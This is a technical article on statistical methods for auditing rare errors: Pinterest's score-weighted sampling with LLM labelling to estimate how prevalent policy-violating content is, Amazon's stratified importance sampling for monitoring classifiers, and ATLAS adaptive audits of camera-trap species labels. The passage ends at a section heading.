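An auditor can give each item its own inclusion probability instead of grouping items by score. Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

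Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score. An item with a very low score is much like a confidently accepted label, because the model rates it as safe and may be wrong. The design gives these items the smallest chance of being checked.

If item $j$ had $C_j$ views on a given day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not, the quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j} .$$

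A violating item with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

Sampling views at random would find few violations. Data scientists at Google noted this in Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) and suggested sampling more heavily from items that are more likely to violate policy. Meta publishes a similar measure for its own platforms, but its *prevalence metric* page gives only an upper limit for violations that people very rarely see.

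### From views and scores to a chance of selection

Pinterest calculates a weight for each item from its views and its risk score $s_j$:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} .$$

$p_j$ is the probability that a single draw picks item $j$. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and scores, respectively, affect this probability, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. With both exponents at 0, every item has the same probability. With $\nu=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the probability is proportional to views, and with both at 1, it is essentially proportional to views times score. New content may not have a score yet, so Pinterest fills in a value such as the day's median to keep the item in the population.

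The system has to draw a fixed number of items, $m$, from a stream that may contain tens of millions. It gives each item a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes a key,

$$\kappa_j = \frac{-\log U_j}{w_j} .$$

The items with the $m$ smallest keys form the sample. A larger weight makes the key smaller, so heavy items are usually chosen, but light ones can be too. For example, if two items have weights of 0.9 and 0.01 and the first item's random number is 0.5, its key is 0.77. The second item has a smaller key only if its random number is above about 0.992. Over all possible random numbers for both items, the second has the smaller key 1.1% of the time, which is its share of the total weight. The computer needs to store only the $m$ smallest keys so far and their items, so it can process the stream in a single pass.

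This method never picks the same item twice, so the inclusion probabilities are not exactly proportional to the weights. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives an example in which the method selects two of four items with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. If the probabilities were exactly proportional, they would be 0.4 for each light item and 0.8 for the heavy one, but they are actually 0.433 and 0.7. Pinterest stores the largest key in the sample, $\tau$, and approximates each inclusion probability as $1-e^{-w_j\tau}$. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, this approximation is almost proportional to the weight, except for items with enormous numbers of views.

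### Weighting by draws or by items

Dobi and colleagues explain their estimator for the simpler case where each draw is independent and can pick an item again. It is a ratio of two *Hansen–Hurwitz estimators*, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1943. Each one divides the value from every draw by the probability of that draw, then averages the results. The average number of violating views over the average number of views gives

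$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i/p_i} .$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the probability that an item enters the sample at all, and it counts each item once however often the draws picked it. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of course notes, compares the two on an imaginary survey of palm trees. Four draws, with probabilities proportional to an island's area, pick one island with 14 trees, one with 25, and one with 50 that comes up twice. Their probabilities per draw are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the total is

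$$\frac14\left(\frac{14}{0.01}+\frac{25}{0.02}+\frac{50}{0.05}+\frac{50}{0.05}\right) = 1{,}162.5 .$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses each island's inclusion probability, $1-(1-p)^4$, which is 0.039, 0.078 and 0.186 for the three islands. It counts each island once and gives an estimate of 947. Both methods are unbiased, and they give nearly the same answer when repeated draws are unlikely. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling with and without replacement usually led to similar estimates, with slightly lower variance without replacement.

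The ratio itself is biased, but the bias shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Pinterest can also use the same sample to make estimates for separate countries or parts of the site, because it stores how each sampled item's views divide among them.

### Two items with equal views

Suppose two items have the same number of views, with scores of 0.9 and 0.01, and both exponents are 1. The first item is 90 times as likely to be picked in any draw. When the second is picked, the estimator divides by a probability 90 times smaller, which gives that item 90 times the weight, so the two effects cancel on average.

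They don't cancel in any one sample. If the item with a score of 0.9 violates the policy, the estimate barely changes, but if the item with a score of 0.01 does, the estimate rises 90 times as much. The largest jumps therefore come from violations to which the model gave very low scores.

Views don't affect these jumps when $\nu=1$. An item with 100 times the views is 100 times as likely to be drawn, and dividing by $p_j$ cancels the difference. Dobi and colleagues suggest setting $\nu$ below 1 to limit how much the weights vary. But if $\gamma=0$ and $\nu=1$, every draw already counts equally in this estimator, and a lower $\nu$ would make draws of popular items count more than other draws.

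### More violations in the sample

Over a year of daily runs, Pinterest compared sampling by views and score with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. With the score included, the violating share of the sample was 6.0 times as high in one policy area, 11.4 times in a second and 10.8 times in a third. Typical daily samples in the three areas were 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 labels.

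These ratios don't show whether the estimates became more precise. Finding more violations helps, but the estimator gives each of them less weight, and it gives more weight to any violation among the low-scoring items. For large samples and $\nu=1$, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\bar g}{m}\sum_j a_j\,\frac{(Y_j-\theta)^2}{g_j}, \qquad g_j = s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon ,$$

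where $a_j$ is item $j$'s share of all views and $\bar g$ is the average of $g_j$ over views. A violating item with a tiny $g_j$ adds a very large term to this sum.

As an invented example, let 95% of views go to items with a score of 0.001 and 5% to items with a score of 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 0.1% and 10% of the views in these groups are violating. With $\epsilon$ left out, the formula gives these results for the same number of draws:

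| Exponent $\gamma$ | Violations in the sample, relative to $\gamma=0$ | Width of the interval, relative to $\gamma=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |

An exponent of 1 finds 14 times as many violations but makes the interval slightly wider. An exponent of 0.5 finds less than half as many violations as an exponent of 1 but narrows the interval by 40%. As in Neyman allocation, the chance of selection should be proportional to the standard deviation, which for rare violations is close to the square root of their probability. If the scores are calibrated, the best exponent is therefore about 0.5, and the item with a score of 0.9 should be about 9 times as likely to be drawn as the one with a score of 0.01, rather than the 90 times that an exponent of 1 gives.

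Pinterest also reports that the smallest change it could reliably detect between two weekly averages was 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% of the usual rate in the three areas. Under the paper's conversion formula, these correspond to daily 95% intervals of roughly 8%, 9% and 7% either side of the estimate. This suggests that the system is precise enough to be useful, but Pinterest gives no matching figures for sampling by views alone, and outsiders can't calculate them because the absolute rates are confidential. In the third area, 10,000 views drawn at random would give the same precision if about 8% of them were violating. If the true rate is much lower than that, the scores must have improved precision a great deal.

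### Effective sample size in the simulation

To warn about uneven weights, Pinterest's dashboards show an effective sample size based on a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i} .$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the weight of draw $i$ in the estimate. The result equals $m$ if all draws have the same weight and approaches 1 if a single draw has nearly all the weight.

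A revised version of the paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), compares this number with actual precision in a simulation. The simulated population has 300,000 items, 0.5% of which are violating. Most items have between 1 and 10 views, but a few have far more. Scores average 0.2 for non-violating items and 0.8 for violating ones. The researchers drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of $\gamma$.

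Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as with no scores. The average estimate was also 7.5% off from the true value, because a few draws with very large weights dominated the ratio.

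A stronger exponent worked better here than in the calibrated example because the simulated scores were not probabilities. An item with a score of 0.5 had only a 0.5% chance of violating policy, while one with a score of 0.8 had a 72% chance. Because risk rose much faster than the score, sampling in proportion to the score still favored high-risk items only moderately.

Kish's formula gave an effective sample size of 4,300 for $\gamma=1$. But the simulated interval was 46% narrower than without scores, and matching it would take about 34,000 draws by views alone. The formula uses only the weights, so it leaves out the benefit of giving light weights to the items most likely to violate. Dobi and colleagues offer a shortcut that estimates the interval from this effective sample size, provided that the weights don't vary much. Here it would wrongly predict an interval about 50% wider than without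 scores.

The formula also failed to detect scores that had become less informative. When the researchers weakened the scores' ability to separate violating items from harmless ones, the interval widened by 27% in the moderate case and 63% in the severe case, but the effective sample size hardly changed. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample, and the revised paper recommends the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough of them. A very low effective sample size is still a useful warning, such as at $\gamma=4$, where it was only about 100 out of 10,000.

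### What confident errors would do

The simulation contains almost no violations that the model confidently missed. Of about 1,500 violating items, 0.004 are expected to score below 0.1, compared with about 23 in the version with severely deteriorated scores.

Adding some violating items with low scores would change the result a lot. The average score is about 0.2, so in a sample of 10,000 with $\gamma=1$, each violating item with a score of 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, while the true rate is only 0.48%. If a tenth of the violating views went to items with that score, those items alone would contribute twice the total variance of the estimate under sampling by views. Even if they received less than 4% of the violating views, that would be enough to cancel the benefit of using scores.

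The production ratios can't show whether a real platform has this many confident errors, because a sample that favours high scores will find many more violations whether or not others remain among the low scores. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few items with large weights can strongly affect a day's estimate, especially when violations are rare. According to the revised paper, the system automatically flags such days, and experts investigate heavily viewed violations that keep reappearing in the samples to decide whether each one reflects a new kind of abuse, an unclear rule or a labelling mistake.

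When Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, since the scores affect only which items the system samples.

### A floor under every probability

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the inclusion probability above zero for every item with at least one view. But *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* notes that very small inclusion probabilities can still make the variance very large.

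The simulation sets $\epsilon$ to one millionth. With $\gamma=1$, this changes the probability for an item with a score of 0.01 by a hundredth of a percent. It matters only for scores near zero, where it is too small to help much. An item with a score of practically zero would have about 200,000 times the average weight, which would distort the estimate as in Basu's elephant example. If such an item entered a sample of 10,000 and violated policy, the estimate for that day would be about 95%. If it was harmless, the estimate would fall to about a twentieth of its usual value.

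How large $\epsilon$ should be is easier to see from another way of writing the design. When $\nu=1$, adding $\epsilon$ is equivalent to drawing a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\overline{s^{\gamma}}}$$

of the sample by views alone and the rest by views times $s^\gamma$, where $\overline{s^{\gamma}}$ is the average over views. In the simulation, with $\gamma=1$, a millionth reserves 0.05 of the 10,000 draws. A daily audit would make one such draw every 20 days.

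Statisticians call this kind of reserve *defensive sampling*. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) explains that it guarantees a limit on the variance, but that too large a reserve loses the benefit of favouring some items. The method also applies when a model has learned from data which items to favour, and *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives error bounds for that case.

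If Pinterest reserved 10% of the draws (an $\epsilon$ of about 0.022 in the simulation), no draw could have more than 10 times the average weight. Each item would keep at least 90% of its previous chance of being drawn, so the variance could rise by at most 11% and the interval could widen by at most about 5%. If a tenth of violating views go to items with a score of 0.01, those items' contribution to the variance would fall from 2 times to 0.7 times the variance of view-only sampling.

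The reserve can also partly correct a badly chosen exponent. In the calibrated example with $\gamma=2$, reserving 10% of the draws narrows the interval from 9.1 to 1.3 times the view-only width. Reserving half narrows it to 0.64 times, close to the 0.60 for the best exponent. The reserve works on individual items much as moderate oversampling works on a confident stratum.

### A language model as the reviewer

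At Pinterest, a large language model rather than a person labels the sampled items. It reads the policy and the item's text and images, then returns a verdict and a short reason. This costs about 95% less than human review and makes a daily estimate possible. The labelling model is separate from the safety models that supply the risk scores.

Before launching an estimate for a policy, Pinterest tests the model and its instructions on a *gold set*, items labelled by policy experts. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and repeats the gold-set tests. A companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), describes these checks in more detail.

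The revised paper compares language models with a single review by a trained person who is not a policy expert. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer of the violations than the person did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. A majority vote of three model labels caught 5 points fewer but wrongly flagged 2.7 points fewer of the harmless items. Since an error rate can't be negative, the person must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. That rate may be lower on ordinary content, because gold sets may contain harder cases. But when violations are rare, even a much lower rate would inflate the estimate, just as an expert's false alarms do in an audit of accepted labels.

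Pinterest could remove this bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it prefers to monitor the labelling model's error rates and leave the published estimate uncorrected. These error rates must be averaged over views, because a gold set that counts every item equally will give the wrong rates if the model makes more mistakes on popular content. The human checks of the daily sample avoid this problem, since Pinterest knows each item's chance of selection and can weight the results the same way as the estimate.

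Uneven weights also make some labelling mistakes distort the estimate much more than others. In the simulated sample, wrongly flagging a harmless item with a score of 0.01 adds 0.2 points to the estimate, as much as a real violation with that score, but wrongly flagging one with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.002 points. If experts can recheck only some of the flagged items, they should start with those that have the largest weights.

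## Amazon's tests on classifiers with few errors: score-weighted draws inside strata

Pinterest draws its whole sample from one pool, so the risk scores determine how many low-scoring items the sample contains. An auditor can limit the scores' influence by fixing the number of audits in each stratum and using the scores only to choose labels within it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), both at Amazon, tested this design in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* on six classifiers, four of which were wrong on less than 4% of items. They had in mind a team that sends experts one batch of items from a deployed classifier and can't adjust the sample once answers start to arrive.

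In *importance sampling*, an auditor draws items with unequal probabilities and weights the results to compensate. *Stratified importance sampling* does this within each stratum.

### Fixed counts and weighted draws

The audit has five steps:

1. Divide the $N$ labels into strata, and give stratum $h$ a share $W_h$ of the $n$ audits, rounded down.
2. Give each label a risk score $s_i$. In any one draw from its stratum, its chance of being picked is $q_i = s_i^{\alpha}/\sum_{k\in h}s_k^{\alpha}$.
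3. Draw $n_h$ labels from stratum $h$ with these chances and have experts check them.
4. Multiply each verdict $y_i$ (1 if wrong) by $\omega_i = 1/(N_hq_i)$, and average the results within the stratum.
5. Average the strata in proportion to their sizes.

The estimator is therefore

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{k=1}^{n_h}\omega_k\,y_k ,$$

where the inner sum runs over the draws from stratum $h$. It is unbiased however bad the scores are, provided that no score is zero and every stratum gets an audit. Rounding down can break the second condition, because a stratum with less than $1/n$ of the labels gets no audits. The auditor should merge such strata with others first, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro did with very small ones.

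The relative weight $\omega_i$ is the stratum's average of $s^\alpha$ divided by the label's own $s^\alpha$. A plain random draw gives every label a relative weight of 1. Like Pinterest's $\gamma$, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the draws favour high scores. Suppose a stratum has four labels, with scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Weight at score 0.64 | Weight at score 0.16 | Weight at score 0.04 |
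|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 6.25 |

With an exponent of 1, an error in the lowest-scoring label counts 16 times as much as one in the highest-scoring label. With an exponent of 0.25, it counts twice as much.

### When scores improve on plain stratified sampling

Weighted and plain draws from a stratum have the same average result, so their variances differ only in the average squared result. For a plain draw this is the stratum's error rate $p_h$. For a weighted draw it is

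$$M_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i\in h}\omega_i\,y_i .$$

With proportional counts, weighted draws therefore have the lower variance when $\sum_h W_hM_h < \sum_h W_hp_h$, which is the same as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\,y_i < \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The average relative weight of the wrong labels has to be below 1. Correct labels contribute nothing, whatever their weight. This condition is equivalent to the paper's second theorem, which averages the differences in variance over the strata, so using the scores can raise the variance in some strata and still lower it overall.

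Because the condition involves an average, a few badly scored errors can outweigh many well-scored ones. One wrong label with a relative weight of 100 cancels the benefit of 198 wrong labels with a weight of 0.5.

As in the calibrated Pinterest example, an exponent of $\alpha=0.5$ is better than $\alpha=1$ when errors occur in proportion to $s$. With $\alpha=1$, the average weight of the errors is exactly 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is $(\overline{\sqrt{s}})^2/\bar s$ within a stratum, which is below 1 unless all the scores are equal.

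If scores split the confident stratum of the 100,000-label pipeline into halves with error rates of 0.2% and 0.8%, weighted draws with an exponent of 0.5 would lower that stratum's variance by 10%. The difference estimator would lower it by 0.2%.

### When strata improve on importance sampling alone

Importance sampling without strata lets the scores move audits from one stratum to another. Let $R_h$ be the share of its draws that fall in stratum $h$ on average. Stratified importance sampling with proportional counts has the lower variance when

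$$\sum_h W_h\left(1-\frac{W_h}{R_h}\right)M_h < \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2 .$$

The right side is the variation between the strata's error rates, which fixed counts remove. The left side is the precision lost because the scores no longer affect how many audits each stratum gets. This loss is large when weighting by score would have put extra audits in strata with many errors.

Suppose each label's score in the pipeline is the error rate of its stratum, and the exponent is 0.5. Importance sampling from the whole pool then makes about 519, 275 and 205 of its 1,000 draws in the three strata. Its standard error is 0.34 points, nearly as low as the 0.33 of Neyman allocation. Stratified importance sampling makes 800, 150 and 50 draws. Because the scores don't vary within strata, its standard error is 0.42 points, the same as that of ordinary proportional allocation. The left side of the condition is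 0.0081, and the right side is 0.0019.

The paper's first theorem gives a different condition. Its proof uses weights for draws from the whole pool in both designs, although the stratified estimator uses weights within each stratum. The result is correct only if $R_h=W_h$ in every stratum, meaning that the scores don't move any audits between strata. According to the abstract, combining the methods gives strictly lower error than either alone "under mild conditions", but importance sampling alone does better in the pipeline, which is an ordinary case.

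### The case against Neyman allocation

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro accept that Neyman allocation would be optimal if the variances were known. They reject it because estimating the variances would take many labels, and a team that sends out only one batch for labeling has no labels to start with.

A rough calculation supports them. When errors are rare, the relative uncertainty of a stratum's standard deviation is about half that of its error rate, so getting it down to 10% takes about 25 errors. At the 0.44% error rate of the paper's proprietary classifier, finding 25 errors in a single stratum takes about 5,700 labels, more than twice the largest audit in the experiments. Few experimenters try to learn variances from a pilot either. Yamin counted 991 trials in the American Economic Association's registry that reported a pilot between 2016 and 2025, and only 24 reported using it to decide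 how to divide the participants.

Rough variances may be available without labels, though. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a weaker model answer each benchmark question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of its answers varied. If $a_h$ is the average agreement among the ten answers in a stratum, the number of labels is proportional to

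$$N_h\left(\sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)}+0.75\right).$$

Within each stratum, they drew questions with equal probability. They had first tried two importance-weighted designs, but neither beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attributed this to the weights, which became very large when the weaker model's confidence was high and that of the model under test was low. The stratified design lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% relative to simple random sampling.

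This is a cautious version of Neyman allocation. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. It shows that a small departure from proportional allocation can work, but not that anyone can find the optimal allocation without labels.

Stratified importance sampling doesn't depend on proportional counts either, so an auditor could combine weighted draws with the 650/210/140 allocation from the pipeline.

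### Six classifiers

The datasets cover breast tumours, handwritten digits (Digits and MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), credit-card defaults and an anonymised industrial task. The correct answers were known, so Marsigli and Lopez de Haro could simulate each audit 250 to 1,000 times. They built strata from simple features such as image brightness, the predicted class or the model version.

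The table gives each design's efficiency, which is its effective sample size divided by the number of labels. Simple random sampling has an efficiency of 1.

| Dataset | Items | Error rate | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 342,035 | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
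| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 285 | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 899 | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

On MNIST, nearly all the gain came from the scores, since strata based on the predicted digit didn't help by themselves. On the breast-cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but combining it with strata did better than random. The combined design's efficiency stayed between 1.51 and 1.68 at all eight budgets tested. However, the classifier made only seven errors on the 285 items, so the result depends heavily on which items it got wrong.

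The credit-default figure of 1.42 is the best result from eight label budgets. With 600 labels the efficiency was 0.87, and it averaged 1.09 over all eight budgets, compared with 1.04 for strata alone and 1.01 for importance sampling alone. In the paper's formulas, every design's variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the efficiency should be about the same at every budget. The differences between budgets are therefore mostly simulation noise, and the real gain on this dataset is probably small.

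The combined design fails most clearly on Digits. The narrow loss on CIFAR-10 with 750 labels seems to come from the choice of strata, because forming them by predicted class instead of brightness raised the efficiency from 1.59 to 2.01.

The proprietary set most resembles a pool of accepted labels, with about 1,500 errors among 342,035 items. With 500 labels, the combined design was well ahead. With 2,500, it was slightly behind importance sampling alone, but the standard errors of the two efficiencies were 0.92 and 0.53, far larger than the difference. Of ten budgets from 250 to 2,500 labels, the combined design was ahead at seven with an exponent of 0.5 and at all ten with 0.25.

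### Choosing the exponent

The MNIST results in the table use an exponent of 0.25. Raising it to 0.5 increased the combined design's efficiency with 100 labels from 8.97 to 14.36. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also compare their design with the adaptive method in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020), which updates each item's chance of selection as labels arrive. They report that the adaptive method consistently did better on MNIST, but with an exponent of 0.5 their simpler design beat it at all six budgets from 100 to 600 labels.

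On the proprietary set, a larger exponent made the results less predictable. With 250 labels and an exponent of 0.25, importance sampling alone had a mean squared error of 5.83 millionths, with a standard error of 0.30 millionths. At 0.5, the mean squared error fell to 4.51 millionths, but its standard error rose to 1.70 millionths. Rare draws with very large weights would produce this pattern. They may also explain why the combined design's efficiency at 0.5 fell from 7.41 with 250 labels to 4.53 with 2,500. Simulations of small audits make fewer draws in total, so they can miss the errors with the largest weights and make the design look better than it is.

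With 2,500 labels, the combined design was about as efficient with an exponent of 0.25 (4.66) as with 0.5 (4.53), and the standard error of the efficiency was less than a third as large with 0.25. An auditor has to choose the exponent before seeing any errors, so 0.25 is the safer choice when nobody has tested the scores.

### Confident errors inside a fixed stratum

In the pipeline, proportional allocation gives the confident stratum its 800 audits regardless of the judge's scores. If the scores imply that only 0.05% of that stratum's labels are wrong, importance sampling from the whole pool with an exponent of 1 would take only about 24 of its 1,000 draws from the stratum, each representing about 3,300 labels.

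Even when the number of draws from each stratum is fixed, weighting those draws by risk score can let one wrong label with a very low score greatly raise the estimated error rate. Suppose the true error rate is 2% and nearly all the confident labels have a risk score of 0.005, but one wrong label has a score of 0.00005. With plain draws, finding that error adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate for all accepted labels. With weighted draws, it adds 0.3 points if the exponent on the score is 0.25, 1 point if it is 0.5 and 10 points if it is 1.

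Real classifiers produce scores like this. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) compared an image classifier's own uncertainty with its loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction was. For some confident mistakes, the uncertainty understated the loss by orders of magnitude. They gave every item a minimum chance of selection, as in defensive sampling. They also advise against relying on the classifier's own uncertainty if another model can supply the score.

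In one of Amazon's tests, a neural network was trained on only 250 images of clothing, and sampling by its own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. The best scores for sampling came from a random forest, a simpler model that took less computation to train. The researchers concluded that a second model doesn't have to be more accurate to be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes.

The scores in the Amazon experiments came from the classifiers under test, and a judge's confidence has the same weakness because it comes from the model that accepted the labels. That confidence also varies little within the confident stratum, so it barely helps the auditor decide which labels to draw. It would be better to weight the draws by a second model's estimates of how likely each label is to be wrong. The second model's error rates don't need to be known, unlike those of a verifier whose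 verdicts are used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. If no second model is available, the auditor can draw the confident labels with equal probability and give up only a modest gain.

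## Species labels from Kenyan camera traps: allocation that learns, and errors that differ in consequence

Amazon's design fixes the whole sample in advance. A team that gets expert answers one at a time can instead use each answer to choose the next label to check. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) present a method for this called ATLAS, which they tested mainly on wildlife records from Kenya.

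The records come from camera traps, which photograph passing animals. Biodiversity credit programmes pay landowners for improving the ecosystems on their land, and the payment depends partly on which species the cameras record. The dataset has 33,403 records, each with both a submitted label and an expert's label, so the researchers could simulate audits.

The submitted labels gave a species diversity score of 8.16, which was 65% too high compared with the 4.94 from the experts' labels. Neither score is a payment, because the programme combines diversity with other measures and the records include some categories that aren't species.

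### Why the mislabel rate is not enough

The score is the *Hill–Shannon diversity*. If $p_s$ is the share of records that show species $s$, it equals

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_s p_s\ln p_s\Big).$$

Five equally common species score exactly 5, and the score falls towards 1 as a single species comes to dominate.

About 18% of the Kenyan labels were wrong, judging by the variance the paper reports. The resulting error in the diversity score also depends on which wrong labels were given. Suppose 1,000 records show 610 cattle and 390 zebras, which gives a score of 1.95. If ten of the cattle are labeled "zebra", the score becomes 1.96. If those ten are labeled "lion" instead, it becomes 2.05. The mislabel rate is 1% in both cases, but the lion errors raise the score by 5.2% and the zebra errors by 0.4%, because the lion errors add a rare species that was never there.

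### One step of the audit

To estimate the mislabel rate, ATLAS sorts the records into 46 strata by submitted label. For the diversity score, it also splits them by camera station, making 300 strata, because wrong labels cluster at particular stations. Before each audit, it predicts every stratum's error rate from the audits so far. In the mislabel-rate tests, the first prediction was 50% for every stratum.

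The method then draws a stratum at random, with chances that it has already fixed, and picks a random unchecked record from it. An expert checks the label, and $y$ is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The step gives an estimate of the overall error rate:

$$Z = \hat\theta + \frac{M_g}{N\,\pi_g}\,(y-\hat e_g) .$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the predicted overall error rate, calculated using the true values for checked records. The drawn stratum $g$ has $M_g$ unchecked records, a probability $\pi_g$ of being drawn and a predicted error rate $\hat e_g$. The formula is the difference estimator applied to a single audit.

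Suppose there are 800 records labelled "giraffe" and 200 labelled "hyena". ATLAS predicts that 1% of the giraffe labels and 20% of the hyena labels are wrong, or 4.8% overall. The hyena prediction is correct, but 3% of the giraffe labels are actually wrong, so the true overall rate is 6.4%. The chance of drawing the giraffe stratum is 59%.

| Record drawn | Chance | Estimate $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe label, wrong | 1.8% | 139.0% |
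| Giraffe label, right | 57.2% | 3.4% |
| Hyena label, wrong | 8.2% | 43.8% |
| Hyena label, right | 32.8% | −5.0% |

No single estimate is useful on its own, and two of the four are far from any plausible error rate. Weighted by their chances of being drawn, however, they average 6.4%, even though the prediction was wrong. Earlier results can influence the chances and predictions without biasing the step's estimate, because ATLAS fixes both before it draws the record. This avoids the bias that comes from pooling pilot labels with later ones.

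### Mixing in proportional draws

The chances come from a mixture of two rules:

$$\pi_g = \varepsilon\,\frac{M_g}{\sum_k M_k} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{M_g\hat\sigma_g}{\sum_k M_k\hat\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_g=\sqrt{\hat e_g(1-\hat e_g)} .$$

The first part samples in proportion to the number of unchecked records, and the second uses Neyman allocation with the predicted standard deviations. ATLAS uses $\varepsilon=0.3$ for the mislabel rate. In the example, the Neyman part splits its draws almost equally between the two strata, and the proportional part raises the chance of drawing from the giraffe stratum to 59%.

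The proportional part matters most for a stratum with a predicted error rate of zero, because the Neyman part never draws from it. The proportional part also limits the weights, as in defensive sampling. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, no record's weight is more than 3.3 times what it would be in a simple random draw.

In the pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels, a planner who expected no errors among the 80,000 confident ones would still check about 240 of them in 1,000 audits, because the proportional part of the allocation guarantees that experts check some. If 2% of the confident labels were wrong, those 240 checks would almost certainly find an error, and the Neyman part would then start drawing from the confident stratum too. If 0.5% were wrong, they would find no errors about 30% of the time.

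Lin and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 1 on four datasets. The chosen value, 0.3, was best on one dataset and within 22 audits of the best on two others. The fourth had very unequal strata and did best near 0.7, apparently because the early predictions concentrated the audits too much.

### Stopping at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If an auditor recalculates it after every label and stops when it looks good, it has many chances to miss the true value, so the real error probability is above 5%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each audited label, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore look at every interval and stop whenever one is narrow enough.

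ATLAS builds its sequence from imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate could be 10%, it uses a gambler who bets part of her money before each audit that $Z$ will be above 10%. If the true rate is 10%, $Z$ averages 10% and the bets are fair, so the probability that she ever multiplies her money by 44.4 is at most 1 in 44.4. If she does, ATLAS rules out 10%. A second gambler bets that the rate is lower. The interval contains every value that neither gambler has ruled out. The two together have at most a 4.5% chance of ever ruling out the true value, which gives 95.5% confidence.

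Neither gambler may bet so much that she could end up in debt. If one draw could produce an extreme value of $Z$, the bets have to be small and evidence builds up slowly. Such values are possible when a large stratum has a small chance of being drawn, so sampling a large confident stratum too rarely also slows the audit. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the best allocation for this kind of audit depends on the stopping boundary as well as the variance of the final estimate.

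The freedom to stop at any time also has a price. By the approximation that Lin and colleagues use to set the bets, the half-width after $n$ audits is at best about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of $Z$ and $\alpha$ is 0.045. An ordinary interval at the same confidence has a half-width of about $2\sqrt{v/n}$. Reaching the same precision therefore takes roughly 1.9 times as many audits.

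### Audits needed on four datasets

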